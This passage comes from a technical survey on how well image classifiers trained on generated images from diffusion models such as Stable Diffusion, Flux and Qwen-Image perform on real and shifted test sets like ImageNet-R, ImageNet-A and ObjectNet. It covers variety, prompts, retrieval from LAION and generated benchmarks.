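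| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0 | 97.6 |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1 | 97.3 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1 | 94.4 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The decline is uneven. Stable Diffusion 3 scored about 9 points higher than Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, both from 2023. SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux-schnell had some of the lowest scores. These are distilled generators, trained to imitate a slower model in only a few steps. SDXL Turbo scored 20 points below SDXL, which is from the same year. Without the distilled generators, the trend is still downward, and no later generator matches Stable Diffusion 1.5.

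The team reused five of the image sets to train models that locate objects and mark their outlines. The models trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images again did best, and those trained on Qwen-Image images again did worst. Because the images were the same, this is only partly independent evidence.

### Why high scores on generated images mean little

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures correctly classified 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures, so it had learned its training set well. The classes in that set are much easier to tell apart than the same classes in real photographs. Across the thirteen generators, accuracy on new pictures from the same generator has a weak negative correlation with accuracy on real photographs, about −0.45.

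*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports a similar difference in specialised images. Its hand-picked generated examples were easier to separate into classes than real images and needed simpler boundaries between those classes.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, explain mathematically when success on generated images carries over to real ones. Let P be the distribution of real images and Q that of generated images, and suppose that the correct label of a given picture is the same under both. If no kind of picture is more than C times as common under P as under Q, then

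prediction gap on real images ≤ C × prediction gap on generated images

The prediction gap here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's predicted probabilities. If the generator never produces some kinds of real picture, no finite C exists and the guarantee fails, so a classifier could be perfect on generated images and wrong on every real picture of the missing kinds.

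The team looked for such gaps with four recent generators: FLUX.2 dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. The generators recreated photographs of four kinds of bear and four kinds of big cat from detailed captions. A neural network could tell the real and generated versions apart almost perfectly, which suggests that the two distributions barely overlap. The team also trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. Its error rate was about 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones.

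Ordinary training would almost never produce that classifier. The team trained 90 networks on generated images with correct labels and found that those with fewer errors on generated images usually had fewer on real ones, with an R² of 0.92 for Qwen-Image. Accuracy on generated images can therefore help to choose between networks trained on the same generator's output, but not to decide which generator makes the best training images.

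### Less variety and poorer texture

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* attributes the decline mainly to a loss of variety. In the newer generators' pictures, the object is usually clear and central, and the background is often plain or blurred. The team measured variety with two statistics based on CLIP features. For each real image, they defined a neighbourhood of similar images.

- Density counts how many generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods.
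- Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood.

A generator that repeatedly makes the same typical picture can have high density and low coverage. Many of the generators whose images produced poor classifiers had high density, and classifiers did better when coverage was higher. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both measures, which suggests that their images are individually unlike photographs and also lack variety.

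Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, found a related bias with a different method. They call a real image typical if it is the closest match to at least one other image of its class. About half the images in each class qualify. Generated images resembled the typical half more than the other, even though the generators had been trained on both.

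*When Pretty Isn't Useful* also tested shape and texture separately. To test shape, it converted all images to depth maps, which keep outlines and distances but no colour or surface detail. To test texture, it used a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The gap between training on real and on generated images was much smaller for shape than for texture.

Poor texture probably explains less of the difference between generators than the loss of variety does. Part of the texture problem comes from the autoencoder, but passing real photographs through either Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder or Flux's lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. The autoencoder therefore can't explain why a classifier trained on Flux-dev's images scored 26 points lower than one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

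### Prompts and guidance settings

The short prompts probably caused much of the decline. In a second version of the experiment, the language model GPT-4.1-nano described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and the generators received the class name followed by this description. Accuracy on real photographs and coverage both rose, most clearly for the generators that had done badly with class names alone. Qwen-Image and Flux-schnell were among the generators that did well with the descriptions, so their low scores in the table come from combining a newer generator with a prompt that gives only the class name.

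This suggests that the variety in newer generators' images comes more from the prompt and less from the generator itself. To test this, the team used only 100 captions per class and made five images from each. This lowered results more for the generators that did well with captions than for those that did well with class names. Captions are an optimistic test because they carry information from real photographs that someone training only on generated images would not normally have. Captions also improved texture very little.

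Ambiguous class names are a less convincing explanation. The 200 classes include "crane", "monarch" and "drumstick", and a generator with little variety might draw the wrong meaning every time. But a classifier trained on real photographs recognised the newer generators' images comparatively well, so most of them must show the right class.

The guidance scale could also explain part of the decline. The team used a scale of 2.0 for every generator, a value that had worked well for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Fan and colleagues found that changing the scale for Stable Diffusion shifted accuracy by up to 17 points, so a poor choice could greatly lower the accuracy of classifiers trained on a newer generator's images. Testing several values for each generator would show how much of the decline remains at its best setting.

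An object detection experiment also suggests that the ranking of generators depends on how people use them. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), the generators edited images, and a detector trained only on generated images scored 54.9 out of 100 with a Qwen model and 30.0 with Flux.2 Dev. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, generators worked from class names, and Qwen-Image came last while an earlier version of Flux did almost twice as well.

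### What to expect on shifted test sets

The decline applies to classifiers trained only on generated images and tested on ordinary photographs. It may be smaller when the training set also includes real photographs, which supply much of the variety that generated images lack.

Newer generators could help or hurt performance on renditions. Some of the early gains came from illustrations that Stable Diffusion produced without being prompted for them. A generator that makes only realistic photographs from a class name would lose that advantage, although SDXL still tends towards art-like pictures when the prompt is short. Newer generators also follow prompts more closely, so they might produce better tattoos or origami when a template specifies them. Repeating Bansal and Grover's experiment with the same 80 templates and a current generator would show whether the overall effect is positive or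 negative.

There is less reason to expect progress on hard photographs. Centred objects on plain backgrounds are the opposite of what ObjectNet contains, and in the experiment by Sariyildiz and colleagues, random backgrounds helped most on ImageNet-A. Detailed prompts could restore some variety, but *When Pretty Isn't Useful* did not test its caption-based classifiers on either benchmark.

*GenSyn10* (2026) provides 60,000 images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, generated with FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512 from highly varied prompts. Its test on unfamiliar data measures how well a detector tells real images from generated ones when the generator is new to it, not how well a classifier recognises objects in unusual photographs.

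Liu, Liang and colleagues tested classifiers on shifted test sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C. They added images from EDM2, a generator trained on ImageNet itself, to about a million ImageNet photographs. Adding three million randomly chosen images raised a ResNet-50's validation accuracy from 69.3% to 72.1%. Choosing images that were faithful to the class but not too typical raised it to 73.3%, and this selection method also gave the best results of those tested on the shifted sets. Variety seems to help under shifts as well, but the experiment does not show what a recent text-to-image generator would add.

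### Real images from the generator's training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images that researchers can also search directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, therefore compared its generated images with real ones retrieved from that collection. For ImageNet, the procedure was as follows:

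1. A language model wrote captions for each class, some with a specified background or a position relative to another object. Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned them into images at a guidance scale of 2.0.
2. For the real images, the team inserted each class name into CLIP's prompt templates and searched LAION-2B for the images and captions closest to each phrase. It removed images that closely matched the test photographs.
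3. From both collections, the team kept the 30% of images in each class that CLIP judged closest to the class name.
4. It fine-tuned the same CLIP model on equal numbers of generated or retrieved images, over a wide range of dataset sizes and with at least three runs at each size.

The team then tested the fine-tuned model's accuracy in two ways, first by having it classify test photographs directly and then with a new final layer trained on ImageNet's own labelled photographs. In the direct test, retrieved images improved accuracy on ImageNet and generated images lowered it. Adding more generated images lowered direct accuracy further but barely changed accuracy with the new final layer.

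The difference was largest for aircraft models. With a new final layer, the classifier's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images, and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved real images. Matching the accuracy from 15,000 real images took 500,000 generated ones.

To find out why, Geng and colleagues added noise to retrieved images and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This left the content mostly intact but introduced the generator's typical flaws. On ImageNet, accuracy hardly fell until the noise was fairly strong. Even heavily altered images were better for training than images generated from scratch, so content differences mattered as well as rendering flaws. For example, generated airliners often had the wrong number of engines, and some flutes looked nothing like flutes.

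LAION-2B includes ImageNet training photographs, so the team also checked whether this gave retrieval an unfair advantage. Removing another 145,370 similar images, 5.6% of the retrieved ImageNet set, made little difference.

The CLIP filter is a possible source of bias. Liu, Liang and colleagues found that keeping the images with the best CLIP scores favours typical ones. When they added three million images, a ResNet-50 reached 71.0% accuracy with this filter and 72.1% with random selection. Geng and colleagues filtered both collections, but this may have put the generated images at a greater disadvantage if they were less varied to begin with.

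### Generation or access to web images

Comparing generated images with retrieved ones separates two possible benefits. Generated images give a classifier indirect access to web images that ImageNet lacks, such as drawings and toys. The generator might also add something beyond those images, such as new combinations of objects and scenes. If retrieved images help just as much, access to web images is enough to explain the gain.

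Geng and colleagues motivate the comparison with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If D is the generator's training data, G its output and T whatever the classifier needs to learn, then

I(T; G) ≤ I(T; D)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Generated images cannot reveal more about real objects than the data behind them. This limits the total information and leaves open how easily a classifier can use it, so generated images could still be a more convenient form of the same information. The inequality also has to count all of the training data. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from a different collection.

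The experiment does not apply directly to Bansal and Grover's results. Its classifier was pretrained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved images were not new training data. A ResNet trained from scratch on ImageNet is trained on few renditions, so web images could help it much more.

*Image retrieval outperforms diffusion models on data augmentation* (Burg, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) trained ResNets from scratch. According to Geng and colleagues, retrieved images worked better than generated ones when real training data were scarce, but the two did equally well when all of ImageNet was used. The second result is consistent with both kinds of image helping in the same way, at least on ordinary photographs.

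For renditions, the evidence is still indirect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that real renditions in the training data nearly double a CLIP model's accuracy on renditions. A direct test would add 1.3 million retrieved images to ImageNet, using the same 80 templates as search phrases, remove near-copies of ImageNet-R pictures from the training set, and measure accuracy on ImageNet-R. If accuracy rose by 14 points or more, generation would have no demonstrated advantage over retrieval. A smaller rise would suggest that generated renditions have some advantage over real ones, perhaps more reliable labels or examples of every class in every style.

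### Realistic and unrealistic edits

Generated images often show impossible scenes, which could explain why classifiers trained on them perform poorly. Liu, Bader and Kim (2025) tested this in *Does Feasibility Matter?* by editing the background, colour or texture of real photographs. They made realistic and unrealistic versions of each photograph, such as a terrier on a lake shore and the same terrier on an oil platform, then fine-tuned CLIP on them to recognise pet breeds, aircraft models or car models.

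The difference was mostly below 0.3 points. For edited backgrounds, the table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary test photographs.

| Training images | Pets | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 95.2 | 84.5 | 92.6 |
| Realistic backgrounds | 95.4 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Unrealistic backgrounds | 95.3 | 85.0 | 93.8 |

Aircraft are the exception, with a difference of 1.8 points. Even for aircraft, unrealistic backgrounds gave slightly better results than unedited photographs. Random backgrounds also helped on ImageNet-A, where some of the combinations were just as odd. Unrealistic changes to an object's colour or texture were more likely to cause problems.

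The background edits kept the object from a real photograph, so the experiment did not measure how often a generator gets the object wrong when it draws the whole picture. The three test sets contain ordinary photographs. The team considered ImageNet unsuitable for this kind of editing because the object fills the frame in many of its pictures. The experiment also leaves untested whether odd backgrounds help on ObjectNet, where real objects lie in unexpected places.

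## What the results have in common, and why ImageNet-A and ObjectNet differ

In nearly every experiment, generated images helped most on sketches and renditions. There is much less evidence that they fail to help on hard photographs. None of these teams reported ImageNet-A results for classifiers trained on both real and generated images, and only Bansal and Grover tested any on ObjectNet. The ImageNet-A results all come from classifiers trained only on generated images, which do poorly on photographs of every kind. Classifiers that do equally poorly on ordinary photographs but were trained on real images score even lower on ImageNet-A.

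### The experiments side by side

The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with training on photographs alone. For classifiers trained only on generated images, the figure in brackets is their accuracy as a percentage of the photograph-trained classifier's accuracy. An empty cell means the team reported no result. ImageNet-V2 represents ordinary photographs because all of these teams tested on it.

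| Experiment | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed training** | | | | | |
| Bansal and Grover, 1,000 classes | −2.0 | +15.1 | +14.0 | | −1.2 |
| The same, fine-tuned generator | −2.5 | +3.2 | −0.7 | | −3.1 |
| Bansal and Grover, 100 classes | +1.2 | +20.0 | +21.4 | | +5.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, six networks | +0.6 to +3.0 | +3.6 to +13.8 | +4.1 to +11.8 | | |
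| **Generated-only training** | | | | | |
| Bansal and Grover, 1,000 classes | −42.3 (38%) | −3.4 (86%) | −4.8 (89%) | | −21.2 (48%) |
| *Fake it till you make it*, 100 classes, class names | −19.8 (76%) | +2.7 (107%) | +5.8 (110%) | −11.9 (54%) | |
| The same, random backgrounds | −20.5 (75%) | −0.4 (99%) | +5.6 (110%) | −3.7 (86%) | |
| *Fake it till you make it*, 1,000 classes | −32.6 (57%) | −12.6 (57%) | −14.3 (65%) | −7.5 (32%) | |
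| Fan and colleagues, 80 templates, 64 million | −19.2 (72%) | +13.5 (143%) | +27.1 (164%) | −7.2 (61%) | |
| Fan and colleagues, captions, 64 million | −13.8 (80%) | +1.0 (103%) | +11.0 (126%) | −2.7 (86%) | |
| Deliberate Practice, 100 classes | −10.1 (87%) | +14.9 (140%) | +15.8 (126%) | −7.6 (77%) | |
| Deliberate Practice, 1,000 classes | −21.6 (70%) | +3.5 (111%) | +12.6 (128%) | −16.0 (46%) | |

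The 1,000-class row for *Fake it till you make it* uses RSB-A1 as its baseline because the standard ResNet-50 scores zero on ImageNet-A, which was built from images that model misclassifies. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* and the fine-tuned Imagen experiment by Azizi and colleagues are absent because neither included tests on a shifted set.

All eight classifiers trained only on generated images were less accurate on ordinary photographs than classifiers trained on real images, and the seven tested on ImageNet-A were less accurate there too. All eight kept a larger share of the real-trained classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-V2. Bansal and Grover's ResNeXt-50, for example, kept 41% of that accuracy on the validation set and 48% on ObjectNet, but close to 90% on sketches and renditions.

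The teams disagree about whether training only on generated images can beat training on photographs when the test images are renditions. It did in six of the eight rows, and the number of classes, the prompts and the number of images all affect the result. The teams also disagree about how mixed training affects accuracy on ordinary photographs. Yu and colleagues found gains, while Bansal and Grover found a small loss.

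The share kept on ImageNet-A ranges from 32% to 86%. The two highest values came from prompts that vary the scene, one using random backgrounds and the other using descriptions of real photographs. The 80 templates, which mostly vary style and picture quality, gave the best results on renditions but only 61% on ImageNet-A. The choice of prompts therefore affects which test set benefits, although the experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

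No classifier in the table has a score on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so any general statement about "hard photographs" combines results from different models, and usually from different training designs.

### A gain on ObjectNet with 100 classes

Mixed training did raise ObjectNet accuracy in one setting. On ImageNet-100, Bansal and Grover compared several kinds of added images, each time adding as many images as there were photographs. The table gives average accuracy in percent for three networks.

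| Images added to the photographs | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| PixMix | 32.7 | 56.6 | 43.9 |
| DeepAugment | 45.2 | 67.2 | 44.9 |
| Diffusion model trained only on ImageNet | 27.9 | 55.0 | 46.1 |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 48.4 | 71.2 | 47.5 |

The generator trained only on ImageNet produced a gain of 3.8 points on ObjectNet, compared with 5.2 for Stable Diffusion, but no gain on sketches. Stable Diffusion's gains on ObjectNet and sketches therefore have largely different causes. The sketch gain requires something that ImageNet lacks, while most of the ObjectNet gain doesn't require a generator trained on web images.

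One plausible cause is the small training set. ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 photographs, so the classifier may still learn from additional views of each object. With ten times as many photographs, the average ObjectNet gain fell to about one point. But this explanation is incomplete, because accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose by only about one point in the 100-class experiment, and a shortage of photographs should have limited accuracy there too.

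The prompts also mattered less than they did for renditions. Images from "a photo of a {class}" raised ObjectNet accuracy to 44.9%, and those from "a rendition of a {class}" raised it to 46.5%. Pictures of renditions probably don't teach a classifier to recognize rotated kitchen utensils, so the difference may come from greater variety of any kind. It could also be chance, since it amounts to about 35 photographs out of roughly 2,100 in the 13 shared classes, assuming ObjectNet's average class size.

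### ImageNet-A at equal accuracy on ordinary photographs

A classifier that often fails on ordinary photographs will fail on hard ones too. Fan and colleagues also trained classifiers on subsets of ImageNet's real photographs, so we can estimate how much of the ImageNet-A deficit comes from this general weakness. The last column of the next table is an interpolation between the two subsets with the closest ImageNet-V2 accuracy. All figures are in percent.

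| Generated training set | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A, real-trained at equal V2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, class names, 64 million | 46.0 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates, 64 million | 49.6 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, captions, 64 million | 55.0 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Muse, captions, 8 million | 51.0 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| Imagen, captions, 8 million | 58.7 | 16.4 | 8.5 |

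All five classifiers trained only on generated images score about two to three times as high on ImageNet-A as the estimate for one trained on real images. Their low accuracy on photographs in general is therefore enough to explain their low scores on hard photographs. On ObjectNet, Bansal and Grover's classifier trained only on generated images has a recalculated effective robustness of roughly 11 points, which supports the same conclusion.

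This comparison doesn't show that training on generated images makes classifiers robust to hard photographs, because the real-trained classifiers learned from far fewer images and trained for less time. The ImageNet-A filter and the choice of ImageNet-V2 as the reference also favour the classifiers trained only on generated images.

Training on a mix of real and generated images avoids the general weakness, but the necessary ImageNet-A scores are missing. Yu and colleagues' classifiers would be the most informative to test on ImageNet-A, because they improved on ordinary photographs as well as on renditions.

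### What makes these photographs hard

Studies of the test sets suggest that framing is one cause. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Ali Borji (2021) drew boxes around the objects in ObjectNet and gave classifiers only the contents of each box. This improved performance by around 20–30% over the whole scene, but recovered only about 10–15% relative to the accuracies Barbu and colleagues originally reported. Limiting the input to the object's outline improved performance further.

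Clutter and small object size thus explain part of the drop on ObjectNet. But most of the 40–45% loss that Barbu and colleagues measured remains after cropping. Unusual rotations and viewpoints are the obvious candidates for the rest, because cropping doesn't change them.

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied framing across several datasets. They cropped and enlarged each image at many zoom levels and positions, and counted it as solvable if any version was classified correctly. With six networks from AlexNet to CLIP, 98.91% of ImageNet images were solvable. This is an upper limit, because the best crop is not known in advance and trying many crops gives more chances to be right by luck.

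The same study found a strong centre bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, with zooming in on the middle of the picture working much better than zooming in elsewhere. The object in both sets therefore tends to be near the centre, where classifiers are usually trained to recognise it. The images vary in how much of the frame the object fills, what surrounds it and, in ObjectNet, how it is turned.

Wrong labels limit how high any classifier can score. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels and crowd workers to check them, and estimated that at least 6% of the ImageNet validation labels are wrong. Human accuracy, about 90% on ImageNet-A and 95% on ObjectNet, gives a rough ceiling for those two benchmarks, so label errors and ambiguous pictures can account for perhaps 5 to 10 points of a classifier's error. Classifiers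 trained only on generated images score more than 60 points below these ceilings.

Recent models come much closer. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with seven billion parameters on about 1.7 billion real, unlabelled images from Instagram. With a linear final layer trained on ImageNet photographs, it scored about 87% on ImageNet-A, 79% on ObjectNet, 91% on ImageNet-R and 71% on ImageNet-Sketch. In the same comparison, Meta's Perception Encoder, which was trained on captioned images, scored about 89% on ImageNet-A and 80% on ObjectNet. Both networks are far larger than a ResNet-50, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the training images, but they do show that a classifier can correctly label most of the photographs in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

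### Why generated images might add so little

Bansal and Grover's FID measurements fit the idea that generated images lack something that hard photographs contain. By this measure of distance, generated images were closer than ImageNet's photographs to ImageNet-Sketch (210 against 248) and ImageNet-R (190 against 225), but farther from ObjectNet (255 against 224) and ImageNet-V2 (223 against 179). These differences match the accuracy results, but the values are unreliable because there were few images per class. The comparison also doesn't identify which property of ObjectNet the generated images lack.

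An object's position in the frame probably doesn't explain why ImageNet-A and ObjectNet differ. *Fake it till you make it* notes that generated images tend to show the object centred and prominent, but Taesiri and colleagues found that objects in the hard photographs are often centred too. Prominence is more likely to matter, because a classifier trained on objects that fill the frame gets little practice with small ones, and Borji's cropping results suggest that small objects are part of the difficulty.

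The 100-class experiment in *Fake it till you make it* provides direct evidence for the role of the background. Random backgrounds raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 7 points. They raised top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the classifier's five best guesses, by 14 points, from 49.1% to 63.1%. The classifier trained on real images reached 68.7%. So on many photographs that the classifier trained on generated images still got wrong, the right class moved into its five best guesses.

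But generated images with unusual backgrounds can be easy to classify. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combined the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP recognised between 94% and 96% of the resulting Stable Diffusion images, but only 67% of the ObjectNet photographs. Images with unusual backgrounds seem to be easy as long as the generator draws a typical object.

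This comparison makes the generated images look somewhat better than it should, because CLIP is unusually good at recognising Stable Diffusion's output. In Bansal and Grover's tests, CLIP without extra training scored 71.9% on generated images and 68.3% on ImageNet photographs, while every other classifier not trained on generated images scored lower on them than on the photographs. Still, CLIP's advantage of about four points is far too small to explain a gap of almost 30.

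A prompt can also name a style more easily than a viewpoint. "A tattoo of a teapot" names the style in one word, but ObjectNet's 50 rotations have no common names. Researchers' choices fit this idea. The 80 templates vary style and picture quality, and *ImageNet-D* varies background, texture and material. But nobody in these studies measured how well Stable Diffusion follows instructions about viewpoint. Yu and colleagues did put camera angles into their prompts, and their example pictures show objects in different postures and from different angles, but without an ObjectNet score we can't tell whether that helped. Newer generators might follow such instructions better. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* reports that they score higher on GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the requested colours, positions and number of objects.

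The filter behind ImageNet-A favours classifiers trained only on generated images, so it cannot explain why they fall behind on that set. It also has no bearing on ObjectNet, whose photographs were chosen without a classifier. The filter does keep the scores of weak classifiers near zero, so a real improvement in such a classifier may barely raise its score.

The missing gain on ObjectNet is more puzzling given how models trained on real web images perform there. Zhang and colleagues tested two vision transformers of the same size, an ordinary classifier and a model trained by CLIP's method on captioned web images. The ordinary classifier scored higher on ImageNet (72.1% against 68.0%), but the CLIP model scored 20 points higher on ObjectNet (54.9% against 34.8%). Web images therefore seem to contain much of what a model needs for ObjectNet, yet adding images from a generator trained on similar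 web images hardly helps.

A loss of variety during generation would explain this. A generator given only a class name tends to produce the typical view of an object and seldom the rarer views in its training data. The density and coverage measurements in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* support this explanation for newer generators, and the benefit of scene descriptions supports it for Stable Diffusion. But CLIP also learned from hundreds of millions of images, so the amount of data could account for some of its lead. Repeating the retrieval experiment by Geng and colleagues on ObjectNet, with equal numbers of real and generated images, could separate the two causes.

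### Generalization or exposure to renditions

When a classifier trained on thousands of generated tattoos succeeds on photographs of real ones, it does so partly because its training set contained that style. Generalization in the stricter sense would mean recognising a lighthouse, for example, in a style that the training set lacked. The question of whether a model has generalized or has already seen the style arose earlier for CLIP, which was trained on web images and did far better than ImageNet classifiers on renditions.

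Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its contents, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the training objective. To separate the effect of language from that of the training set's contents, they recovered the original Flickr text for more than 400,000 ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP models on those pairs. They concluded that the more varied training images were the main cause and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. An ImageNet classifier trained with generated images gets some of that variety indirectly, through the image generator.

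In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether the web images help because they include near-copies of the test pictures. They removed images from LAION until the remaining ones were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training photographs are. CLIP models trained on the reduced collection lost accuracy on some test sets but still did well overall.

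In their later experiment, they removed all clear renditions instead of only the closest matches. This had a much larger effect, roughly halving accuracy on renditions. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model benefits greatly from having seen drawings, even if none was nearly the same as the one it is tested on. This is evidence that Stable Diffusion helps mainly through exposure to the style, and not only by reproducing ImageNet-R pictures from its training data.

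A classifier can become much better at recognizing renditions without training on any. In the 100-class experiment, DeepAugment, whose images are only distorted photographs, added 17 points on both sketches and ImageNet-R, about four-fifths of what Stable Diffusion added.

This does not show that generated images work in the same way. The prompt "a rendition of a {class}" gave much better results than "a photo of a {class}", and the fine-tuned generator lost nearly all of the benefit. Both results link the gain to what the pictures depict, as does another of Bansal and Grover's experiments, in which Stable Diffusion made variations of ImageNet photographs without being told the class. These images have the generator's typical texture, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on ImageNet-R and 3.6 points on sketches. Many of them did not clearly show the intended object, which may have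 hidden some of the benefit. In a survey of 20 annotators, only 54% of judgements on such images were positive.

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested how well 26 algorithms handle distribution shifts on eight datasets, training more than 100,000 models. The shifts included misleading correlations, such as a colour that accompanies a shape only in training, and attribute values that were rare or absent in training. Algorithms that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if they were designed for only one.

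Generated images do not follow this pattern, since large gains on renditions come with little change on ObjectNet or ImageNet-V2. One reason may be that Jeon and colleagues considered only algorithms that need no information about the test data, so any improvement had to come from a better way of learning. A list of prompts that includes sketches, toys and origami supplies information about ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, even if nobody chose it for that purpose, and one would expect exposure to those styles to produce a narrow gain. The comparison is loose, however, because their study used neither ImageNet nor generated training images, and several of its datasets contain only simple shapes or computer-rendered objects.

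### Test sets made by image generators

Because hard photographs are expensive to collect, some researchers generate their test images. These test sets can expose weaknesses in classifiers trained on photographs, but they are unsuitable for judging whether training on generated images helps with hard photographs, because the classifier has trained on the same kind of image as the test. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, the ResNet-50 trained on Qwen-Image pictures recognised almost all new pictures from that generator but only a tenth of real photographs.

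*ImageNet-D* began with the large pool of images that CLIP mostly classified correctly. To make the benchmark difficult, Zhang and colleagues kept only the images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all misclassified. People then checked that each remaining image was valid and showed a single class. This left 4,835 images, 3,764 of which vary the background. A ResNet-101 not used in the selection scored 12.6% on them, compared with 32.3% on ObjectNet.

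This procedure, like the one behind ImageNet-A, produces a test set made up of mistakes that the selecting models share. All four models here had learned from real images. A classifier trained on Stable Diffusion images would score better both because it makes different mistakes and because its training images share the generator's style. Its score could rise sharply without any improvement on real photographs of objects in odd places.

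*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), which uses no such selection, measures how accuracy falls as a change in an image grows stronger, for example from light to heavy snow. For each class and kind of change, the team trained a small add-on to Stable Diffusion that works like a slider for the strength of that change. The benchmark has 14 changes of style or weather, each at five strengths, and the team used it to compare more than 40 classifiers. The sliders leave the object's shape and the layout of the picture mostly intact, so they do not reproduce ObjectNet's rotations and viewpoints.

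Generated images differ from ImageNet photographs even before any change is made to them, and this alone makes classifiers trained on real photographs less accurate. Dünkel and colleagues reduced the difference by learning a new "word" for each class from the ImageNet photographs and using it in the prompts, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the unchanged generated images from 68% to 74%. The remaining difference would still favour a classifier trained on generated images.

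The labels of generated test images also need checking, because a strong change can remove the object. The team's automatic filter caught 88% of the images that no longer showed the right class and discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based on CLIP caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones, including many difficult images, which made the classifiers look more robust than they were.
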